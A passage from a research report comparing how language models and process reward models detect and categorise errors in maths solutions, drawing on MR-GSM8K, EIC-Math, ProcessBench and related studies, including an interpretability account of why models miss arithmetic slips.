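Most failures occur when a model notices an error but doesn't locate it correctly. GPT-4-Turbo noticed something wrong in nine out of ten flawed solutions but identified the right step in only about half. When it found the right step, its explanation was acceptable about 95% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of the errors the models seemed to notice reflect indiscriminate flagging, especially by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also rejected most correct solutions.

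These rates also depend on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues added three worked examples, two with correct solutions and one with a flawed solution, most models became more willing to accept solutions. Claude 3 Haiku's detection rate for flawed solutions fell from 51.7% to 8.1%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 29.6% to 1.0%. The o1 models changed little. An experimenter who used different example prompts for two error categories could easily mistake this effect for a difference between the categories.

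Newer scores are scarce. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, tested 72 small models on reasoning benchmarks including MR-GSM8K, and report that Qwen2.5-32B rivals GPT-4-Turbo at this kind of task. That is progress towards smaller and cheaper models, but it doesn't show how today's strongest models would score.

### Can written reasons stand in for categories?

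The annotation manual comes close to defining categories by listing calculation errors (11 × 11 = 133), formula errors (multiplying a speed by days instead of hours), misunderstandings of the problem, and missing plus or minus signs. But the list is explicitly open-ended, and annotators wrote free text instead of choosing from it. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many errors of each type the dataset contains, and no one seems to have published a categorization of the annotators' explanations.

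Sorting these reasons into categories would take some judgement. In one of the manual's sample reasons, Samantha is 31 and Raymond is 6 years older, but the solution makes him 25. The reason gives the correct sum, 31 + 6, followed by the comment that the model "misunderstood the age difference". A person sorting the reasons could file this under wrong operation, misreading or faulty concept. In the manual, annotators were also asked to mention every plausible view of an error, so that a grader could recognise a good explanation in different wording. A reason written this way may fit several categories at once.

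Assigning a category to each of the 1,571 error reasons would still be worthwhile. The dataset already includes the first wrong step of each flawed solution, so anyone could then calculate how often a verifier locates arithmetic slips and how often it locates misunderstandings, without grading the verifier's own explanations. The categories would have to share one false-alarm rate, as in other datasets that pool them.

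The evidence so far is only anecdotal. Zeng and colleagues say that many models were insensitive to calculation errors, and they give an example in which GPT-4-Turbo accepted a solution that computed 11/8 × 72 as 90 instead of 99. This is evidence that a strong model of the time could miss a simple arithmetic error, but not that it missed such errors more often than other kinds. They also found models rejecting correct algebra. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo rejected a solution because it treated the equivalent equations 112 − 3x = 85 and 3x = 112 − 85 as different.

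### How reliable is automatic grading?

The published scores for explaining errors depend on GPT-4-Turbo, which compared each model's explanation with the annotator's. Zeng and colleagues checked its judgments against those of human experts on 1,668 explanations, all for errors that the models had located correctly.

| | Experts accepted the explanation | Experts rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo accepted it | 960 | 218 |
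| GPT-4-Turbo rejected it | 82 | 408 |

GPT-4-Turbo and the experts agreed 82% of the time, but GPT-4-Turbo accepted 35% of the explanations that the experts had rejected. The gap between their totals varied by model. GPT-4-Turbo accepted 732 of GPT-4's explanations, while the experts accepted 677. For a Llama-2-70B model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, GPT-4-Turbo accepted 139 and the experts accepted 99. For GPT-3.5, each accepted 73.

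These mistakes barely affect the MR-Score, which rises from 0.495 to 0.512 for GPT-4. They would matter more in a table of results by category. For example, if the grader were more lenient with vague explanations of misunderstandings than with explanations of a wrong sum, models would seem better at explaining misunderstandings than they are. The experts' check doesn't separate explanations by type of error, so this can't be ruled out.

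The fine-tuned Llama-2 model's training data included about 5,000 flawed solutions with injected errors. GPT-4 wrote them with instructions to imitate common student mistakes, such as calculation mistakes, conceptual misunderstandings and wrong formulas. On MetaMath-7B's solutions, where the errors occurred naturally, the model flagged 73% of the flawed solutions but also 68% of the correct ones, and it located and properly explained only 6.3% of the errors. Training on injected errors didn't help much with natural ones, at least for this model and this amount of data.

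### Successors, and a coarse split

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) introduces MR-MATH, a dataset inspired by *MR-GSM8K* but with harder problems, which separates invalid steps from redundant ones. The PRM Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B scored between 60.0 and 77.3 on four measures of detecting invalid steps, and between 42.7 and 54.5 on the same measures for redundant steps. This suggests that redundant steps are harder for that PRM to detect than invalid ones. But "invalid" covers arithmetic, logical and conceptual errors together, so the scores can't be used to compare how well the PRM detects each of those.

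*MR-Ben* (2024) extends the MR-GSM8K design to 5,975 questions in subjects that include mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, logic and coding. Models have to locate an error and analyse it. OpenAI's o1 models again did well, while many others scored far lower. The paper's main results are average MR-Scores for each model, and it does not appear to break down the mathematics results by type of error.

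Human annotators can record a category along with the first wrong step. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), three annotators marked the first error in each flawed solution and labelled its type. If they disagreed, they saw each other's labels and reasons and went through up to two rounds of revision. The benchmark covers science and logic but has no mathematics section.

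## EIC-Math: nine kinds of injected error, with calculation errors caught least

EIC-Math gives every error a category, unlike PRM800K and MR-GSM8K, but none of its errors are natural. Li and colleagues built it in 2024 by having GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that each contained a single error of a chosen type. Its 1,800 flawed solutions cover nine error types, with 100 cases of each type from GSM8K and 100 from MathQA, a set of multiple-choice problems at about the level of a graduate admissions test. The two strongest models in the study, GPT-4 and GLM-4, missed calculation errors far more often than any other type.

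### The nine types

Most of the examples below inject an error into a solution to the same GSM8K problem. Tony goes to a store 4 miles away on Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday. He walks at 2 miles an hour on weekends and runs at 10 miles an hour on weekdays. The task is to find his average time per trip in minutes. The trips take 120, 24 and 24 minutes, or 168 in total, so the average is 56.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
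|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Only the result of a sum | 168 / 3 = 55 |
| Counting | A count | Three trips become two, so 168 / 2 = 84 |
| Context value | A number taken from the problem | Tony runs at 20 miles an hour, so 4 / 20 = 0.2 hours |
| Hallucination | An invented fact | Congestion adds 20 minutes on Tuesday |
| Unit conversion | The relation between two units | 2 hours × 50 = 100 minutes |
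| Operator | One operation | 168 + 3 = 171 |
| Formula confusion | A formula that doesn't apply | The area of a 3-by-7-foot door is 3 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 20 (from a problem about painting) |
| Missing step | A necessary step is absent | Sunday's 2 *hours* go straight into the total, so 2 + 24 + 24 = 50 |
| Contradictory step | A number taken from an earlier step | Sunday's 120 minutes become 140, so 140 + 24 + 24 = 188 |

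Only the first example contains a false equation. The other eight have correct arithmetic but use the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. A verifier can therefore catch those eight by comparing the step with the problem or with earlier steps, but it has to redo the division to catch the first.

The calculation type matches what this report calls an arithmetic slip. Like ROSCOE's list, this one has no "logical" or "conceptual" type. The closest to conceptual errors are the unit conversion, operator and formula confusion errors, which Li and colleagues group as "common sense errors". The rule for generating a "contradictory step" produces a copying mistake rather than the faulty logic its name suggests.

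GPT-4 received a rule for each type and five worked examples. It picked a step, changed it according to the rule, and updated the later steps that depended on it. The researchers then dropped cases in which the final answer was still right. Evaluators examined ten cases per type from each source and found that 92.5% of the 180 were as intended. So about one case in thirteen may not contain exactly the labelled error, and the researchers don't break these cases down by type.

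### How often models noticed each type

In all four of the study's tasks (noticing, locating, naming and correcting the error), the model first labels the solution correct or incorrect. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions that each model labelled incorrect, averaged over the four tasks and both sources. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023.

| Type | GPT-4 | GLM-4 | GPT-3.5 |
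|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 68.1 | 46.8 | 36.6 |
| Contradictory step | 93.4 | 85.9 | 64.0 |
| Missing step | 93.5 | 87.8 | 52.5 |
| Counting | 95.5 | 83.9 | 51.8 |
| Hallucination | 96.8 | 94.9 | 64.5 |
| Context value | 98.6 | 93.3 | 58.1 |
| Unit conversion | 98.8 | 88.4 | 35.4 |
| Operator | 98.8 | 94.9 | 61.9 |
| Formula confusion | 99.5 | 97.5 | 62.9 |

GPT-4 scores 25 points lower on calculation errors than on the next-lowest type, while its scores on the other eight types lie within about 6 points of each other. GLM-4 has an even larger gap. GPT-3.5 does slightly worse on unit conversion errors than on calculation errors, which Li and colleagues attribute to weaker models knowing less about units.

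The gap is just as large in the simplest task, where the model only has to say whether the solution is correct and why. GPT-4 caught 61% of calculation errors on GSM8K and 66% on MathQA. Its lowest rate for any other error type was 92% on GSM8K and 87% on MathQA.

The paper's headline figures, 26.3% for calculation errors (the hardest type) and 45.6% for hallucinations (the easiest), are different because they average scores on all four tasks over six models instead of measuring detection alone. The calculation figure also understates how badly the models did on these errors, because the naming task raises the average. Models named calculation errors correctly 31.2% of the time, well above the 21.5% average for all types, but this reflects little skill.

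### "Calculation error" as the default name

When models had to choose an error type from the list, they often chose "calculation error" for other types of error. Li and colleagues ran this task on GSM8K with six versions of the prompt, which gives 600 attempts per type. GPT-4 answered "calculation error" 1,943 times and was right 401 times, or 21%. On contradictory steps, it answered "calculation error" 379 times and gave the correct type 160 times. On operator errors, it answered "calculation error" 336 times and gave the correct type 179 times.

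Models correctly named missing steps least often, in an average of 2.9% of cases. GPT-4 noticed nearly all of them but usually called them calculation errors or contradictory steps. Those labels can be reasonable. In the Tony example, a reader who sees 2 + 24 + 24 could say either that a conversion is missing or that the solver used the wrong number for Sunday.

The order in which the prompt listed the categories also affected accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 correctly identified hallucination 29% of the time when it came last, as in the standard prompt, and 79% of the time when the list was reversed. Accuracy on missing steps was low even when that category was at the top of the list. Using a language model to categorize errors will probably produce some similar mistakes, particularly other kinds of error being labelled as calculation errors.

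### Telling the model what to look for

In another experiment, Li and colleagues used prompts that named the type of error. They report average gains of 45.9% in locating errors and 47.9% in correcting them, with most of the improvement coming from weaker models. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's score for locating errors rose from 0.147 to 0.294, while GPT-4's rose from 0.843 to 0.878. Gemini Pro corrected 84% of the GSM8K errors when told the error type and at most 25% otherwise.

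Naming the error type in the prompt also reveals that the solution contains an error, which accounts for part of the gain. This makes it even more surprising that GPT-4 still marked 30% of solutions with calculation errors as correct when the prompt named and explained the error type, compared with 34% without the hint. The hint evidently didn't lead it to redo the calculations. For every other error type, GPT-4 marked at most 3% of solutions as correct when given the hint.

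### Could a model score well by flagging everything?

The tables above include only flawed solutions, and LLaMA-2-7B is an example of the problem this causes. It caught 67.5% of calculation errors over the four tasks, about the same as GPT-4, and its rates for the other error types were no better on the whole.

Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 50 flawed and 50 correct solutions for each error type, but they report only F1 scores. These scores allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. The estimates below assume that F1 treats correct solutions as the positive class, which fits the very low scores of models that rejected nearly everything. They also assume that the main test used the same prompt, which asks for a verdict and an explanation. Each figure is the percentage of solutions that the model called incorrect.

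| Model | Source | Calculation errors | Other eight types | Correct solutions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 61 | 97 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | MathQA | 66 | 95 | 36 |
| GLM-4 | GSM8K | 32 | 92 | 24 |
| GLM-4 | MathQA | 34 | 83 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 44 | 56 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | MathQA | 33 | 51 | 22 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | GSM8K | 58 | 53 | 58 |

On GSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B rejected correct solutions about as often as flawed ones, so its detection rate there doesn't show that it could detect errors. GPT-4 did detect errors, including many calculation errors. GLM-4 was good at detecting eight of the nine error types, but it flagged solutions with calculation errors only slightly more often than correct ones.

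The ranking of the error types holds when correct solutions are included. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on each source, and calculation errors had the lowest F1 of the nine types every time for both GPT-4 and GLM-4. Indiscriminate flagging can't explain this result, because the false alarms should be roughly the same whichever type of error is mixed in.

The required answer format may have made calculation errors harder to catch. The prompts for commercial models asked for a verdict and then an explanation, so a model that followed this order had to give its verdict before writing out any checks. That matters more for a wrong division than for an invented traffic jam. Models that reason at length before answering don't have this restriction, so GPT-4's 68% shouldn't be used as an estimate for them.

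### Do injected slips resemble natural ones?

The results depend on which model writes the errors. Li and colleagues repeated the test for three of the error types, using 300 cases written by GLM-4 instead of GPT-4. GPT-4 then caught 82% of the calculation errors, up from 68%, and GLM-4 caught 61%, up from 47%. GPT-4's rates for missing steps and unit conversions hardly changed. The calculation errors may have been easier to catch because GLM-4's wrong results were further from the right ones. Both models still missed calculation errors most often, but for GPT-4 the gap between these and the other types was about half as large, so the size of the gap depends on how the errors are injected.

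Calculation errors that models make naturally could be harder or easier to catch than those in either set. GPT-4 chose a step and changed its result whether or not the calculation was difficult. In the example it was given to imitate, 48 / 2 becomes 12, a kind of calculation models seldom get wrong on their own. Natural errors are more likely to involve awkward numbers, as in the 11/8 × 72 error in MR-GSM8K that GPT-4-Turbo missed, and a verifier of the same kind as the model may struggle with those numbers too. But natural errors can also be far from the correct value, which should make them easier to catch.

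EIC-Math also has equal numbers of each error type, whereas arithmetic errors were rare in ROSCOE's GSM8K chains. So we can't tell from the 68% alone how many bad solutions a verifier would let through in practice.

Calculation errors were about equally hard to catch in solutions of two to nine steps, and their position in an eight-step solution made little difference, so length and position don't explain the low detection rate. GPT-4 was able to reject these solutions when they also contained another kind of error. Adding a wrong number from the problem to a solution with a calculation error raised its detection rate from 61% to 98% or more, in a test with 50 cases for each of two arrangements.

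Models did better on this dataset when the solution stopped at the wrong step than when it continued to an answer, which hints at why they miss some errors. The later steps repeat the wrong number and calculate correctly with it, which may make the solution look more coherent.

### Why a model can add and still miss a wrong sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside four small models, using problems much simpler than GSM8K's. Each solution adds two single-digit numbers and then repeats the total in a sentence, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The model has to complete a statement saying whether the solution is valid or invalid. The researchers put a wrong two-digit number in the equation, in the final sentence, or in both.

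A model succeeded only when it rejected the flawed version and accepted the matching correct one, so a model that flags everything would score zero. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Model | Wrong number in the sum only | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5 | 41.0 |

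All four models scored 100% when they had to do the sums themselves. The contrast is clearest in the math-specialised Qwen model, which almost never missed a mismatch between 16 in the sum and 13 in the sentence, but almost always accepted 5 + 8 = 16 if the text then said Jane had 16 apples.

These models have 28 or 32 layers, stacked in order. At each position in the text, every layer adds to a running vector called the *residual stream*. Layers also contain *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier positions. A head in layer 12 can use only what the layers below it have produced, at its own position or any earlier one.

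1. **Finding the relevant connections.** Bertolazzi and colleagues ran each model on pairs of flawed and correct prompts and estimated how much each internal connection affected the choice between "valid" and "invalid". Between 100 and 900 connections, under 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the behaviour. Most of them sat in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.
2. **Identifying what they do.** Several attention heads there respond to matching digits. They link the digits of the final answer to those of the sum strongly when the two agree and weakly when they differ. The researchers named them *consistency heads*. These heads compare two written numbers, and neither of the numbers has to be right.
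3. **Testing whether the heads matter.** The researchers took prompts with the same wrong number in both places and replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads (six in Qwen-2.5-1.5B) with amplified patterns from a prompt where the numbers disagreed. All four models became much better at rejecting the solutions.
4. **Finding where the model computes the sum.** A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal state. Probes could recover the correct sum reliably only in the upper layers, above the ones where the comparison takes place. By the time the model has 13 available, the check for consistency is over.
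5. **Moving the sum to where the check can use it.** The researchers added the internal state from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which contains the correct sum, to the state in layer 1. Accuracy on the doubly wrong prompts rose by around 81% (presumably percentage points, as it started at 12.4%). The ability to catch single errors didn't decline markedly.

Of the four models, Phi-3-Mini was the only one in which probes found much of the correct sum in the middle layers, and it was also the best at catching the doubly wrong prompts. This offers some extra support, but with so few models it could be a coincidence.

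This account fits EIC-Math fairly well. GPT-4's rewritten solutions carry each wrong result forward, so a calculation error leaves every later number in agreement with it, while a contradictory step leaves a visible mismatch. But matching digits can't fully explain GPT-4's results, because it caught nearly all the operator errors, and 168 + 3 = 171 contains no mismatched number. Rejecting that step requires some grasp of what an average is. Bertolazzi and colleagues caution that they studied only small models and single-digit addition, so we can't conclude that GPT-4 missed calculation errors for the same reason.

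If the account carries over, it should help for the model to write out the sum again before giving a verdict, because a number it has written becomes part of its input and is available from the first layer on, much as in the last experiment above.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a calculator

Code offers a more direct remedy, and by 2025 several projects were using it for calculation. *VerlTool* (2025) gives a problem-solving model a Python interpreter because calculation in prose is prone to numerical errors. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) gives a verifier tools for calculating with units and comparing numbers within a tolerance, though it judges final answers rather than steps. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) leaves calculation errors off the list of errors its step verifier looks for, because function calls can often handle them. This is sensible, but if such a verifier caught few calculation errors,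 the low rate would reflect its instructions.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that checks equations while a language model is still writing. The program passes each completed equation to a computer algebra system, which substitutes sample values for any variables and evaluates both sides numerically. If the two sides differ, the program deletes whatever the model has written after that step and adds a short note with the two values, and the model continues from there. A check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and needs no second language model.

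They tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics.

| Model | Correct answers without checks | Correct answers with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers in which the program found a failed equation and stayed about the same among the rest. This took 6–7% more text.

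These are gains in solving problems, not detection rates. Some of the flagged answers must have been ones that would have turned out right anyway. When Elimelech and colleagues applied the same checks to Qwen3-30B's uninterrupted answers, they flagged more than half, although only 37.6% were wrong. So at least 15% of all the answers were flagged but correct. Some of these probably contained a real slip that the model later repaired, and others may have been false alarms, for instance on an equation meant only as an approximation.

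The program also checks each equation without reference to the problem. It can't detect a misreading, a poor strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise, as Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge. Among the Tony examples, a calculator would reject only 168 / 3 = 55, the kind of error that GPT-4 was worst at catching. It would accept the equations in all the others, which illustrate kinds of error that GPT-4 detected at rates above 93%.

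## ProcessBench: four kinds of error defined, none recorded

Every error in EIC-Math has a category because GPT-4 was told which kind to insert. ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, contains naturally occurring errors without category labels. It has 3,400 solutions, 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families wrote the solutions, and human experts marked the first error in each or confirmed that it had none. ProcessBench names four kinds of error in its definition of a wrong step, but the experts weren't asked to record which kind they found.

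### Four kinds of error, sometimes in the same line

The examples below use the equation √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives x² − x − 6 = 0, whose roots are 3 and −2. Only 3 solves the original equation, because √4 is 2, not −2.

| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | Wrong calculations, algebra or use of formulas | x² − x − 6 = (x + 3)(x − 2) |
| Logical | Invalid deductions, unwarranted assumptions, flawed reasoning | "−2 solves the squared equation, so it solves the original" |
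| Conceptual | Misunderstanding or misusing a concept | "√4 can be 2 or −2, so −2 works too" |
| Completeness | Missing conditions, constraints or justifications that affect validity | "The solutions are 3 and −2", with no check of either |

These are easy to classify because the solver spells out the mistaken thought or, in the last case, plainly omits the check. But a solver who believes that √4 can be −2, or that squaring can't add solutions, might also write only "The solutions are 3 and −2". An expert can see that this line is wrong but can't tell which of the last three kinds of error produced it.

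Zheng and colleagues cite "the intractability of intentional categorization" as their reason for not recording the kinds of error. They also told the experts that the list was not exhaustive and to rely on their own judgement.

ProcessBench's sample item shows how one error can fit several categories. The problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then infers the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) from the symmetry of cosine about 180°, and uses it to turn cos 208° into cos 28°. The right answer is 152. The experts marked the step with the false identity, which looks like a wrong formula and therefore a mathematical error. It could also be a conceptual error about what the symmetry means. Since the graph of cosine really is symmetric about 180°, it could even be a logical error, a false conclusion from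 a true premise.

Even if the experts had recorded the four kinds, the first, "mathematical errors", would be too broad for comparing arithmetic slips with other errors, because it includes both wrong sums and misused formulas. In EIC-Math, GPT-4 caught calculation errors least often and formula confusions most often, and a single rate for "mathematical errors" would hide that difference.

### Three matching answers from at most five experts

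Models divide their solutions into steps very unevenly, so Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide every solution again into logically complete paragraphs. Qwen altered the text in under 0.5% of cases, and the researchers dropped solutions whose final answer had changed. Each paragraph counts as one step, so a single wrong step may contain a calculation, a deduction and an assumption.

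The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam. Many still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which made the labelling slower and less accurate, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions. PRM800K's labellers had only the final answers.

Three experts labelled each solution independently. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth, until three agreed. They discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They also discarded the few solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong final answer but no error that the experts could find. In total, they discarded about 30% of solutions.

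| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions kept | 207 | 594 | 661 | 759 |
| – first three experts agreed | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| – five experts needed | 12.1% | 16.2% | 23.1% | 26.6% |
| Correct solutions kept | 193 | 406 | 339 | 241 |
| – first three experts agreed | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |

Experts agree less often on flawed solutions than on correct ones, partly because they have to choose the same step as well as agree that there is an error. Agreement on both falls as the problems get harder.

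The percentages exclude discarded solutions. With those included, the first three experts agreed on roughly 46% of the solutions they labelled.

More than a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions needed five experts, two of whom disagreed with the final label. A verifier that picks a different step in one of these solutions may agree with one of the experts, but it still gets no credit.

### Which errors the vote probably removes

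If five experts give only two different answers, at least three of them must agree. ProcessBench therefore discards a solution only if the experts give three or more different answers, for example two votes for step 3, two for step 5 and one for "no error".

The discard rule probably affects some kinds of error more than others. Experts have little to argue about when a step gives 17 × 23 as 381 instead of 391. One of them might overlook such a slip in a long expansion and call the solution correct, but that creates only a second answer, which isn't enough to discard the solution.

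Experts can much more easily assign a completeness error to different steps. Suppose a solver divides an equation by x and never considers x = 0. One expert may mark the division, another may mark the later line that claims to cover every case, and a third may find the missing case too trivial to count. Some logical errors have the same problem, for instance when a solver makes an unstated assumption in one step that doesn't lead to a wrong result until two steps later. Conceptual errors could be easy or hard to locate, depending on whether the solver states the misconception or only acts on it.

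So ProcessBench probably contains fewer completeness errors, and perhaps fewer logical ones, than the models originally made. This is an inference from the voting rule, because no published data show what the discarded solutions got wrong. The discarded solutions may also belong to especially hard problems, which is the concern Zheng and colleagues raise.

### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

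The researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other sets. The experts then found wrong steps in many of the solutions with right answers.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |
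| Their share of all flawed solutions | 3% | 16% | 24% | 34% |

These solutions probably have a different mix of errors from the rest. An arithmetic slip usually carries through to the final answer, as in the notebook problem, but an answer can still be correct when a claim is unproved. For example, a solver may find the largest value of an expression by trying a symmetric case and never show that nothing larger is possible. Errors in such solutions are also harder to catch for a verifier that solves the problem itself and compares final answers, because the two answers match.

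Some PRMs, such as Math-Shepherd, are trained on automatic labels, which rate a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer. Zheng and colleagues argue that these labels are unreliable when so many right answers come from flawed reasoning. Math-Shepherd located 14.2% of first errors on Omni-MATH, compared with 29.8% for the PRM that Zheng's team trained on PRM800K's human labels. The two PRMs start from different base models, however, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

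Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a PRM on a mixture of human step labels and final-answer labels, then again without the step labels. Without them, its average F1 on ProcessBench fell from 65.8 to 56.2, but its ability to pick a solution with the right answer from a set of candidates hardly changed (74.4% and 74.2%). A PRM can apparently learn to recognise promising solutions without learning where flawed ones go wrong.

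### Why difficulty can't stand in for error category

Verifiers find first errors less often on the harder of ProcessBench's four problem sets. ProcessBench doesn't record error categories, so this shows that verifiers are better at catching arithmetic slips only if we assume that grade-school solutions represent arithmetic slips and Olympiad solutions represent faulty logic. The table gives the percentage of first errors that three critic models located and the percentage of correct solutions they passed.

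| Model | | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | First errors located | 70.0 | 54.4 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| | Correct solutions passed | 91.2 | 76.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | First errors located | 72.5 | 43.3 | 31.0 | 28.2 |
| | Correct solutions passed | 96.9 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |
| o1-mini | First errors located | 88.9 | 83.5 | 80.2 | 74.8 |
| | Correct solutions passed | 97.9 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 91.7 |

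GPT-4o also gets much worse at recognising correct solutions. These contain no errors, so a different mix of error categories can't explain this drop. Harder mathematics evidently lowers GPT-4o's accuracy even when there is no mistake to find, and it presumably accounts for some of the missed errors as well.

Llama-3.3-70B is a less clear case. It passes almost as many correct solutions on the hard sets as on GSM8K but locates fewer than half as many first errors. A different mix of errors could be part of the explanation. But several other things change along with difficulty:

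- Flawed solutions get longer, from 5.3 steps on average in GSM8K to 8.6 in Omni-MATH, and the share with at least ten steps rises from 3.4% to 29.2%.
- The authors of the solutions change. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct wrote 37 of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions, but the researchers left the weakest models out of the two Olympiad-level sets. Stronger models may make subtler errors of every kind.
- The labels become less certain, as the experts' votes show.

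The assumption about which errors occur where is doubtful too. Arithmetic errors were rare in ROSCOE's GSM8K chains, and advanced problems also produce calculation errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced proofs, sorts the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted, and 15 of the 112 had a computational error. (This is a share of the misses. It doesn't give a detection rate, because the number of computational errors that GPT-5.5 caught isn't part of the breakdown.)

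Arithmetic slips also vary in how easy they are to notice. A wrong result for 25% of 48 stands out more than a wrong coefficient in the expansion of a tenth-degree polynomial. Separating the effect of difficulty from the effect of category would require detection rates for arithmetic slips and logical errors on both easy and hard problems.

### The right step for the wrong reason

ProcessBench requires a verifier to give only the number of the first wrong step. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that critic models sometimes give the right number without correctly diagnosing the error. In a problem about handshakes, a critic flagged step 2, as the experts had, but its analysis got the graph theory wrong, and its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. Another critic flagged the right step of a geometry solution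 but did not identify the solver's misuse of the Pythagorean theorem.

ProcessBench gives both critics full credit. If its items had error categories, the geometry case would count as a detected formula or conceptual error, even though the critic never identified it as one.

Tang and colleagues therefore changed the scoring. A critic must also correct the solution and reach the right final answer, but it may place the error one step off, because they found many errors that could reasonably belong to either of two neighbouring steps. In one solution about remainders, for example, the solver identifies a wrong pattern in step 3 and applies it in step 4.

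The table compares F1 scores under the two sets of rules. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the original scores come from single answers instead of the majority votes that Zheng and colleagues use in their main results.

| Model | Rules | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Original | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| | Stricter | 88.0 | 81.1 | 53.0 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Original | 75.6 | 60.7 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
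| | Stricter | 68.9 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 20.0 |

The scores fall only a little on GSM8K, which fits the results on MR-GSM8K, where GPT-4-Turbo could usually explain an error once it had located it. o1-mini's score falls by more than half on Omni-MATH.

The new rules require a critic to finish an Olympiad-level solution correctly, which it may fail to do even after explaining the error perfectly. The two studies also used different prompts. For both reasons, it would be wrong to conclude that more than half of the critic's original successes were lucky.

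The correction rule would also make logical errors appear harder to detect than arithmetic ones, simply because they are harder to repair. A critic can fix an arithmetic slip by redoing one calculation and following the rest of the original plan, but needs a new plan if the original rests on a false assumption. MR-GSM8K avoids this problem by asking for a written reason and comparing it with an expert's, but ProcessBench has no expert reasons to compare with.

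Tang and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether injected errors resemble natural ones. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert errors into correct solutions and trained a critic on the results. The inserted errors were mostly basic arithmetic mistakes and mixed-up variables. Training on the full set lowered the critic's accuracy at judging and correcting solutions from 53.0% to 49.0%. Training instead on critiques of real model solutions, written with a correct solution at hand, raised accuracy to 58.3%.

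### Later work on ProcessBench

ProcessBench is still in regular use. *LSR-Ben* reports ProcessBench F1 scores of 84.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.1 for GPT-5.5, both with extended reasoning, and 78.3 for the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. All three are below the 87.9 that Zheng and colleagues reported for o1-mini in 2024, but the prompts and sampling may differ. Disputed labels probably keep any verifier well below 100.

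No one appears to have published error categories for ProcessBench's items, or detection rates by category. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) instead sorts a verifier's failures by whether it was too strict, too lenient or picked the wrong step. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) trains a PRM with separate error categories, but its ProcessBench table gives scores by problem set.

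*Grounding the Score* (2026) added error categories to VisualProcessBench, a similar dataset with step labels for problems with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned every wrong step to one of five categories: visual misinterpretation, logical error, calculation error, knowledge error or incompleteness. People then verified the results. The same could be done for ProcessBench's 2,221 flawed solutions. The human check would matter because GPT-4 often mislabelled other errors as "calculation errors" in EIC-Math.

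*LSR-Ben* applies ProcessBench's first-error task to science and logic problems and, unlike ProcessBench, records error categories. With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.5 missed 43.2% of computational errors and 16.5% of logical ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 18.9% of computational errors and 28.1% of logical ones. The computational errors come mainly from chemistry and physics and the logical ones mainly from logic puzzles, so the subject may explain part of the gap between categories for either model.

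## PRMBench: detection rates for eight kinds of injected error

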